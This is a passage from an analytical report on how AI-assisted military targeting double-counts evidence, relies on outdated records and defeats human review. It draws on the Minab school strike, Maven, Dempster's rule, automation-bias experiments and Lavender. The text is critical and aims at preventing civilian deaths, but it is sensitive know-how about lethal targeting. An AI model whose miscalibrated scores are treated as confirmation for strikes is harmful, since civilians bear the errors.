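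The medical experiment is the clearest evidence that models can recognise something and still fail to use it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found an even wider gap on logic problems. Models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time when they had to solve the problem. An analyst who asks a model whether two reports share a source, and gets the right answer, can't assume that the model's overall estimate reflects that answer.

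Even a model that adjusts for dependence between reports can adjust by the wrong amount. Haiku gave related reports too much weight although the prompt stated exactly how related they were, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro gave three acknowledged copies less weight than one report. Opus and Sol adjusted by the right amount until Shao and colleagues imposed a rule that overrode their calculation. Kawada and Kellis found a similar pattern with other kinds of evidence, in which the same information improved weaker models and harmed stronger ones.

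The results reflect more than one kind of failure, so a single instruction is unlikely to fix them all. The evidence favours removing exact copies before the model reads them, because a warning had no effect on some models and too strong an effect on one. Removing reports that are only partly related would discard real information, so a system would instead need an estimate of how strongly their errors are related, and a test of whether its model uses that estimate properly.

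### What does not transfer to targeting

None of these experiments used targeting data. The models read text about abstract states, invented people, fictional disputes and medical trials, while a targeting system also handles images, coordinates and intercepted messages. The error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a military system double-counts evidence.

The near-perfect results for Opus and Sol depend on unusually complete information. Nobody can tell a targeting system that an anonymous account is right 65 per cent of the time and that its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with another's. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words and withheld some of the numbers. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 before. This drop doesn't show that the models reasoned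 badly, because they could hardly have matched an answer that depended on missing numbers. But their earlier accuracy is weak evidence of how they would perform when the dependence is uncertain. The starting probabilities were also much higher than they would be in a district where 1 building in 20 is military.

Small changes to a system can also affect its accuracy. When Shao and colleagues reworded the request for an answer, Haiku wrote much shorter replies, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The armed forces have not published which models, prompts and methods of grouping reports their deployed systems use, so an outsider cannot tell whether a military system behaves more like Opus, Haiku or Luna.

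The military could use a test proposed by Shao and colleagues to check whether a counting instruction improves its own model's probabilities. The evaluators would need cases whose true answers they know, such as buildings of confirmed function, but not exact probabilities. They would run the deployed model on the same cases with and without the instruction, then compare the average squared error of its probabilities, known as the Brier score. Running the models need not cost much, since Shao and colleagues paid between $0.43 and $80 for 14,400 answers from each of the four commercial models. Confirming what enough buildings are used for would probably be harder.

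## Outdated records and warnings that never arrive

An old record can cause a false identification even if nobody made a mistake when collecting the evidence. Analysts might attach every report on the imaginary warehouse to the right building and count each source only once, but their file would still be wrong if the army moved out after they wrote it.

### How quickly records go out of date

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 2 per cent of the sites in a target database change use every year. After one year 98 per cent of the records are still right, after two years 98 per cent of those are, and so on. If the changes occur at a steady rate λ, the chance that a record has become wrong after t years is:

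P(wrong) = 1 − e^(−λt)

For a seven-year-old record and a rate of 0.02 a year, the probability that the site has changed is 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13 per cent. In a database of 1,000 such records, about 130 would describe a site that has since changed. The probability rises to 18 per cent after 10 years and 33 per cent after 20. Some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years out of date, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

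Some of those 130 sites would be empty and others would have passed to a different military unit, so not all would contain civilians. The formula also leaves out records that were wrong from the start.

Some sites change much faster than the average rate suggests. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sites, perhaps those on the edges of growing towns, change at 10 per cent a year and the other 900 at 1.1 per cent, which keeps the average at about 2 per cent. After seven years, about 50 records in the smaller group and 67 in the larger one would be wrong. Re-checking the 100 fast-changing sites would find about 50 errors, while re-checking 100 sites at random would find about 12.

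One new observation can matter more than the record's age. Suppose every site that has changed is now in civilian use, and that a new fence and a separate entrance appear at 40 per cent of the sites that have changed and 4 per cent of those that haven't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an analyst who sees a new fence and a separate entrance should raise their estimate of the chance that the record is wrong from 13 to 60 per cent.

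### When silence counts as evidence

If a file contains no objections, someone may have looked for signs of change and found none, or nobody may have looked. The file may look the same either way, but only a search provides evidence that the record is still right.

How much evidence it provides depends on how good the search was. Let *d* be the chance that a check raises an alarm if the site has changed, and *f* the chance that it raises one if the site has not. The likelihood ratio of silence, in favour of the record still being right, is:

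(1 − f) / (1 − d)

If nobody checked the site, *d* and *f* are both zero, the ratio is 1, and the lack of a warning is no evidence that the record is still correct. If a check would catch 90 per cent of changes and raise false alarms at 5 per cent of unchanged sites, the ratio is 9.5. The table applies this to the 1,000 seven-year-old records, 130 of which are wrong.

| Check | Share of records without an alarm that are wrong |
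|---|---|
| Nobody looks | 13% |
| A good check (catches 90% of changes) covers one record in ten | 12% |
| A weak check (catches 50%) covers every record | 7.3% |
| A good check covers every record | 1.5% |

A commander who knows that the system has a good check, but does not know that it covers only a tenth of the records, might assume an error rate of 1.5 per cent when the true rate is 12 per cent.

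Repeated reviews don't help if every reviewer reads the same old file. A reviewer who confirms that the file lists a naval facility has learned nothing new about the building, so treating three such reviews as three confirmations counts the same evidence three times.

People relied on outdated records to choose targets long before they had AI. In 1999 the CIA used old maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting American airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times (2026), military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

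### The school beside the naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. that Saturday, the start of Iran's working week. Satellite images showed at least six precise hits inside the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy compound and a seventh that appeared to have struck the school directly.

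The missile probably hit the building the Americans had aimed at. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, had labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates. By this account, the strike resulted from a false identification.

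Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New York Times's figure of at least 175 came from Iranian officials. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 civilians killed, and Reuters (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that 150 students died. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's September figure was more than 150, including at least 123 children. The totals are fairly close, but the number of children ranges from at least 123 to 168. The highest figures come from the Iranian side, which had a motive to exaggerate but also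 the best access to the site.

The school building was once part of the base. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to Newswav. CNN reported that an image from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

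*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says Reuters also found written evidence of the school in Iranian business listings and in archived copies of the school's website, which placed it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images and a school's own website are unlikely to share an error, so they count as independent evidence.

Journalists knew in hindsight which building to look up, whereas the military had thousands on its lists. But an analyst could have searched a public map by coordinates without already knowing that the site was a school.

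This evidence also complicates the explanation that the intelligence was simply old. The Decoder, citing the *Times*, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been there for about three years and the play area for about two. CNN's sources said the record itself was more than 10 years old. Both could be true if someone added newer images to the file without changing the old label. In that case, an analyst could have caught the error by looking again at an image the military already had.

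### The note in an unconnected tool

According to The Decoder, one analyst apparently noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database and the information never reached commanders. Analysts later reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

The Decoder credits this account to the *Los Angeles Times*. But the DIA had given its response to Bloomberg, and the newspaper appears to have republished Bloomberg's June article. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) also mentions the analyst's concerns but attributes them to "public reporting", so it isn't separate evidence that the note existed.

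Kaine writes in the letter that the Pentagon ignored the concerns and kept revalidating the school as a target, which suggests that someone responsible for the record knew about them. In Bloomberg's account, however, the decision-makers never saw the note. Connecting the two systems would help if the warning never reached reviewers, but not if they read it and rejected it. Kaine therefore asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts, and what happens to a target after someone reports one.

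The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA has been building an automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, according to The Decoder. Asked about these problems, a DIA spokesperson referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts and did not directly address the flaws or the delay.

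A finished MARS might have carried the 2019 note into the target record, but only if engineers had connected MARS to the tool the analyst used. Someone would also have had to act on the note. Iran's navy was a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to The New York Times. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators still did not know in March why nobody had done so.

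The no-strike list should have been a second chance to catch the mistake. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that everyone knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Hegseth cut the office responsible. Because the list was incomplete, not finding a school listed at that address would have been weak evidence that none was there.

Harici writes that, according to CNN's sources, Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one full-time employee before the war. Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied that only one person was doing this work but would not give further details. Even if the lower figure is right, a team of ten might not have found this school among thousands of targets.

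### The alerts that commanders bypassed

Besides the analyst's note, the target databases carried warnings to commanders that their intelligence was years old, CNN reported on 7 July. According to Common Dreams, the warnings included the phrase "needed to be re-vetted" about the targets. A senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list, and CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings out of "expediency". Both MIDB and MARS carried the warnings, so finishing the new database would not by itself have prevented this.

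The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives much the same account as Harici and Common Dreams. All three summarise CNN's article, which relied on three anonymous sources, so they amount to a single report.

An age alert is much weaker evidence than the analyst's note. If the database flags every seven-year-old record and 13 per cent of them are wrong, 87 of every 100 alerts concern a site that hasn't changed. People who see many alerts like these may learn to dismiss them. But dismissing all 100 leaves 13 wrong records on the list, and the alerts don't show which 13. Commanders could have learned from the 2019 note that this particular alert mattered.

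Analysts did update some records before the war. According to Harici, they started with mobile targets and sites that immediately threatened American forces, and left fixed facilities for later. This order made sense for protecting American troops but was less suited to preventing false identifications. If a missile launcher has moved, a strike based on an old record will often hit an empty spot, whereas a strike based on an old record of a building may hit civilians who have since moved in.

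The military was also working very fast. According to earlier reports that The Decoder summarises, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, and American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. But speed on the day of the attack is only part of the explanation. If checking one site against a recent image and a public map took 20 minutes, which is a guess, checking 1,000 would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 analysts. Even if the checks took longer, analysts could have spread them over several years, because the base had probably been on a target list for a long time.

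Albergotti's sources described it as a "deliberate target", meaning planners had chosen it in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. They said people would have reviewed the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. Vetting, a fuller check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it, The Decoder reports.

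### Conflicting accounts of AI's role

By March, investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error. Officials told The New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that it was probably an ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can search far more images and public information than people can.

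Klare calls AI's role unclear but also says the school was on an "AI-generated target list". This conflicts with Albergotti's account, in which people compiled the list over decades.

Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) reports that officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes. Staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag this kind of problem. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

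Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That denial is less convincing if Palantir has not been able to examine the records of the strike.

| Account | Main explanation | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Old intelligence that nobody verified | Unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti, March | Analysts missed visible changes and public information | Not the cause, and might have prevented the error |
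| Bloomberg in June, relayed by The Decoder | A note in an unconnected tool and an ageing database | Not one of the two central failures |
| CNN in July, relayed by Harici | Senior commanders bypassed alerts | Not part of the explanation |
| Bloomberg in September, relayed by Erfan | Old intelligence and images, and staff cuts | Over-reliance on AI contributed |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People may have put the site on the list years ago, and Maven may still have recommended it in February. Defense One reports that Maven identifies potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as the DIA's databases. If the DIA's record labelled the school as military, Maven could have recommended it as a target based on that label. An officer who saw both the record and the recommendation would then have had only one piece of evidence, the DIA's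 label.

Staff could have safely relied on Maven to catch outdated records only if it was checking for them. Engineers have since given Maven the ability to reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that in February it could not do this, or did it badly. If so, the lack of a warning about the school was almost no evidence that the records were current. Staff would have been mistaken to treat it as a check, if they did.

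Albergotti argues plausibly that AI could have prevented the strike, but his argument concerns a different use of the technology. A program that compared every record with current maps and images might well have found the school. But by his account, the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and used software to compare satellite images for changes only when a human reviewer had noticed an anomaly. He could not establish whether anyone had requested such a comparison for Minab.

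The explanations all depend heavily on unnamed officials, who may want to protect their own part of the system. Someone at the DIA would have reason to stress that commanders bypassed the alerts, while someone close to the commanders would have reason to blame the database or the software. Outsiders can't tell which sources had which motives.

Outlets with very different politics relayed Bloomberg's September investigation. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) comes from Iran's state broadcaster, Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) from a Russian daily, and Erfan from a partisan American newsletter. Relaying can distort a story, as in Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI for the strike although the article lists AI as one cause among several.

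Knowing who gave the final order also would not settle what AI contributed. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. That could be true whether or not Maven recommended the school. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

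### An inquiry that remains unpublished

A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cohen reports that within a week the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. CNN's sources said officials also knew within days how the mistake had happened.

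The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance and suggested that Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment. A US official replied that a separate inquiry, under a general from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage because the agencies involved should not investigate themselves. That is a reasonable argument for an independent inquiry, but one source said both could have gone ahead at the same time, with the DIA's review serving as evidence.

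The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The US official said the later delay was due to a need to examine failures that went back years. Meanwhile, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews with those involved. Cohen's sources thought this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes, which would make it the second useful warning that didn't reach the people choosing targets.

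Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said that month that old intelligence might have contributed but that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the unreleased findings would help to answer that legal question.

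### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises. The software now reassesses old intelligence, flags anomalies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source evidence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

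Re-checking a target adds independent evidence if it uses new information, such as a satellite image from last week. A language model that rereads the old file adds no independent evidence, but it might flag a contradiction that people had missed, such as a playground image filed as "naval facility".

Open sources can supply independent evidence because the people who write a school's website have not seen the target database and won't repeat its errors. How much this helps depends on how many civilian sites appear online. Suppose again that 130 of 1,000 records are wrong, all because the sites are now in civilian use. If a search finds a civilian listing for 70 per cent of these sites and mistakenly finds one for 5 per cent of the others, it will flag about 135 sites, 68 per cent of them correctly. About 4.5 per cent of the unflagged records will be wrong, compared with 13 per cent of all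 records before the search.

In a rural district with few websites, the search might find only 20 per cent of the changed sites. Then 37 per cent of the flags would be right, and 11 per cent of the records with no flag would still be wrong. Analysts used to the search in cities could easily trust unflagged rural records too much.

Public listings can be wrong or outdated, and one directory may copy another. Software may also attach a listing to the wrong building. The models in Zhang and Wang's tests often accepted a false location close to the true one. Software with the same weakness could assign a school's listing to the base next door, or treat a post about the base as evidence about the school.

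Extra open-source evidence can therefore prevent or cause a false identification, depending partly on how the military uses it. If a public listing can only delay a strike until someone has looked again, a false listing wastes time. An enemy could exploit this by listing an arms depot as a school, which is a reason to check a flagged target with a new image instead of removing it automatically. If posts can also help put a site on the target list, claims like those about the quarry at Thaqban could add to the errors. The Yeshiva World does not report any rule that limits open-source evidence to delaying strikes, or how many outdated records the new checks catch and how many false alarms they raise.

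The Yeshiva World notes that Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it correctly flags a building as a school, a person still has to change the official record. Until someone does, the correction has the same weakness as the analyst's 2019 note, and another headquarters could draw up a strike list from the old entry.

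## How the errors combine, and whether human review removes them

Suppose the file on the warehouse holds four reports of armed men. Software that treats them as independent calculates a 98.6 per cent chance that the warehouse is military. But three of the reports copy the fourth, a post, and counting that post only once lowers the chance to 24 per cent. Suppose also that, if the warehouse is civilian, there is a 20 per cent chance that the post describes a neighbouring military building. The chance that the warehouse is military then falls to 14 per cent.

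The post also describes the site as it was seven years ago. At the rate used earlier, 2 per cent a year, 13 per cent of sites change use in that time. If every military site that changes becomes civilian, and no civilian site becomes military, the probability that the warehouse is military falls to 12 per cent. The evidence has raised that probability from 5 per cent to 12, while the officer's screen shows near-certainty.

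The table gives the correct probability for each combination of these errors.

| Errors in the file | Probability that the warehouse is military |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| Old information only | 85.7% |
| Copies only | 24.0% |
| Doubtful link only | 20.8% |
| Copies and old information | 20.9% |
| Doubtful link and old information | 18.1% |
| Copies and doubtful link | 13.6% |
| All three | 11.9% |

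The copied reports and the doubt about which building the post described each weaken the case against the warehouse so much that fixing only one helps little. If analysts only replaced the copies with four independent reports, the probability would rise from 12 to 18 per cent. If they only settled which building the post described, it would rise to 21 per cent. Doing both would raise it to 86 per cent. An army that fixed one problem and saw little improvement could wrongly conclude that the problem did not matter.

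Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, 500 of them military, and three accounts repost everything a fourth account posts. The fourth posts about 60 per cent of the military buildings, which is 300, and 10 per cent of the civilian ones, which is 950. The software finds four reports for each of these 1,250 buildings and gives each building a 98.6 per cent chance of being military. If that estimate were right, about 18 of them would be civilian. The true number is 950, and it would be about 989 if the posts were also seven years old.

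### Why calibrated parts can give an uncalibrated whole

Each of the four accounts could pass a calibration test. When any one of them posts about a building, that building is military 24 per cent of the time, and software that relied on one account would correctly estimate the probability at 24 per cent. The overconfidence appears only when the software multiplies the four ratios, so testing the parts separately can't reveal it.

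Averaging can make the opposite mistake and understate the combined evidence. Suppose half the buildings in a set are military, and two calibrated detectors each give the same building an 80 per cent chance of being military. Averaging gives 80 per cent, which is right if one detector duplicates the other. But if the detectors are independent, each supplies odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying these gives 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. The scores are the same in both cases, so software can't choose the right rule from the scores alone.

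### Why the highest scores are the most inflated

Commanders usually start at the top of a ranked list, and scores that are right on average can be badly wrong there. Suppose 1,000 sites each have a 50 per cent chance of being military, and the software's estimates typically miss that figure by 10 percentage points, as often too high as too low. The ten highest scores will average about 77 per cent, but only about half of those ten sites will be military. Those sites rank highest because the software overestimated their chances the most.

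Searching more sites makes this worse. With 10,000 such sites, the top ten scores would average about 84 per cent because the software would have more chances to overestimate, but still only half the sites would be military.

Real sites differ in their true chance of being military, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the true chances also typically vary by 10 points around 50 per cent, the top ten of 1,000 sites will have an average score of about 88 per cent and an average true chance of about 69. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Calibrated scores would avoid it, because 88 per cent of the sites with a score of 88 would be military. In this example the software could calibrate its scores by moving each one halfway back towards the average of 50.

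Selection also concentrates the effects of copying. If the four accounts in the earlier district of 10,000 buildings copy one post for only a tenth of the buildings and report independently on the rest, about 184 buildings will have all four reports, 88 military and 96 civilian. About 95 of the 96 civilian buildings will have all four because of copying. A fault that affects one building in ten can therefore cause nearly all the mistakes at the top of the list.

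### Dempster's rule and strong conflict

When sources contradict each other, some fusion methods can turn the contradiction into certainty. The best-known example comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability in which part of the belief based on a source can be left uncommitted. For example, a sensor reading might be represented by 0.6 on "military" and 0.4 on "military or civilian", where the 0.4 is uncommitted because it doesn't favor either possibility. These numbers are called masses and add up to 1.

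Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. Every product goes to whatever the two answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule then discards the conflict and scales up what remains until it adds up to 1. For any answer A:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

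Here K is the total conflict. In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which K is large. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 0.99 chance of concussion and a 0.01 chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their chances for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so K is 0.9999. The rule then divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives exactly 1, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

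In a targeting version of the example, one source reports that a building is almost certainly a school, another reports that it is almost certainly a clinic, and each gives a 0.01 chance that it is a command post. Combining the two reports with the rule identifies the building as a command post. A human analyst would more likely suspect that the sources were describing two different buildings.

Defenders of the rule reply that the problem lies in the inputs. By giving concussion a mass of zero, the first doctor declared it impossible, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both doctors are completely reliable, only a tumour remains possible, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same zeros. The defenders propose discounting each source according to its reliability. If each doctor is 90 per cent reliable, 0.1 of each one's mass goes to "any of the three". Combining the discounted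 masses then gives about 47 per cent each to meningitis and concussion and 1 per cent to a tumour, and leaves 5 per cent undecided.

The defence is mathematically correct, but it depends on engineers never letting a false zero into the system. Software that passes on only its two most likely categories in effect assigns zero to all the others. Users also can't see the conflict in the final answer unless the system displays K beside it. Ronald Yager's variant assigns the conflict to "unknown", so in Zadeh's example a tumour gets 0.0001 and "unknown" gets 0.9999. This result is less useful for making a decision but much harder to misread.

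Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent, so counting the sensor reading above twice would raise the mass on "military" from 0.6 to 0.84. Public descriptions of Maven do not identify which combination rule it uses, if any.

### The reviewer as one more source

Armed forces usually answer concerns about such errors by pointing to the person who approves each strike. That person's approval is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. If a reviewer approves 95 per cent of military buildings and 10 per cent of civilian ones, the ratio is 9.5. The ratio falls to 1 if the reviewer approves 95 per cent of both, and approval then gives no information about whether a building is military.

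Whether a reviewer can catch these errors depends largely on what they can see. A reviewer who sees only a marker on a map and the figure 98.6 per cent cannot tell the 300 military buildings from the 950 civilian ones. Reading the four reports may not help, because the reports look alike for military and civilian buildings. A new satellite image, a call to someone who knows the town or a search for civilian listings could distinguish them.

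*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) provides plausible figures for a more capable reviewer. In its worked example, an organisation catches 50.0 per cent of errors without a separate checker and 91.1 per cent with one, while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of correct items. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of military staff. The table applies them to the 1,250 buildings.

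| Review | Civilian buildings left | Military buildings left | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 300 | 76% |
| Sees only the fused result, rejects 5% of everything | about 903 | 285 | 76% |
| Fresh evidence, catches 50% of errors | 475 | 285 | 63% |
| Fresh evidence, catches 91.1% of errors | 85 | 285 | 23% |
| Two such checks with unrelated errors | 8 | 271 | 3% |

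The software sent so many civilian buildings for review that even the reviewer who catches 91.1 per cent of them leaves a list on which nearly one building in four is civilian. A second reviewer makes the list much safer only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

More accurate software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

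### Experiments on deference to machine advice

A reviewer with fresh evidence can still disregard it because it contradicts the software's output. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for unjustified rejection of its advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a security setting, run in 2022. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that their adviser had been extensively tested, others that testing was still under way.

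People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29 per cent as familiarity increased, then fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points.

Switching wasn't always a mistake, because Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice would be right, which made it wrong about half the time. Participants received no feedback during these rounds, so the experiment measured their response to a description of the adviser rather than to its track record.

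A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates good switches from bad ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university, using the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer.

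When the AI gave wrong advice, the civilians followed it an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI.

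Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure probably overstates distrust. It comes from 1,592 civilian and 516 cadet rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people had already chosen correctly and had no reason to switch. Similarly, the 18 and 8 per cent figures may understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, because some of the people who received it were already wrong.

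The results offer some reassurance about trained officers, but the comparison has weaknesses. The cadets answered three years after the civilians and had scored 77 per cent during practice, while the civilians had scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a 12-minute survey in which no lives were at stake.

Even modest deference to the software can remove much of the benefit of a good review. Suppose, as an illustration, that the reviewer who catches 91.1 per cent of errors accepts the software's answer without checking it in 8 per cent of cases. The number of civilian buildings left on the list would rise from 85 to 154. If the reviewer did this in 18 per cent of cases, the number would rise to 240, and 46 per cent of the list would be wrong.

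The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Officials reportedly described that kind of reliance at Minab, where staff had expected Maven to flag a problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

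Real cases are hard to classify. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof attributes this largely to automation bias, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues cite the same event as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it. The Navy's investigation supports Kahn and colleagues on one important point, since Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

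### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most detailed public account of hurried review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify people as militants. Lavender appears to have relied mostly on surveillance data, so the case is better evidence about review than about open sources. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

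About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 1,250 buildings in the hypothetical district in about seven hours.

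Checking a random sample was much better than trusting an untested score. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error would put the true accuracy between about 87 and 93 per cent. But even if accuracy was 90 per cent across all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. The officers also gave reasons to doubt the 90 per cent figure. One said the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative".

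Another officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked "at a lower threshold". People who score just below a threshold are less likely to be militants than those who score above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Overall accuracy falls to 80 per cent, but an officer who relies on the old sample will still believe it is 90 per cent.

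Checking for men could have removed few of these errors. If 100 of every 1,000 marked people were civilians and 20 of those civilians were women, the check would leave 80 civilians among 980 people, lowering the error rate from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent. The same officer said the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Listening for a man's voice would not catch this kind of misassociation.

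The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

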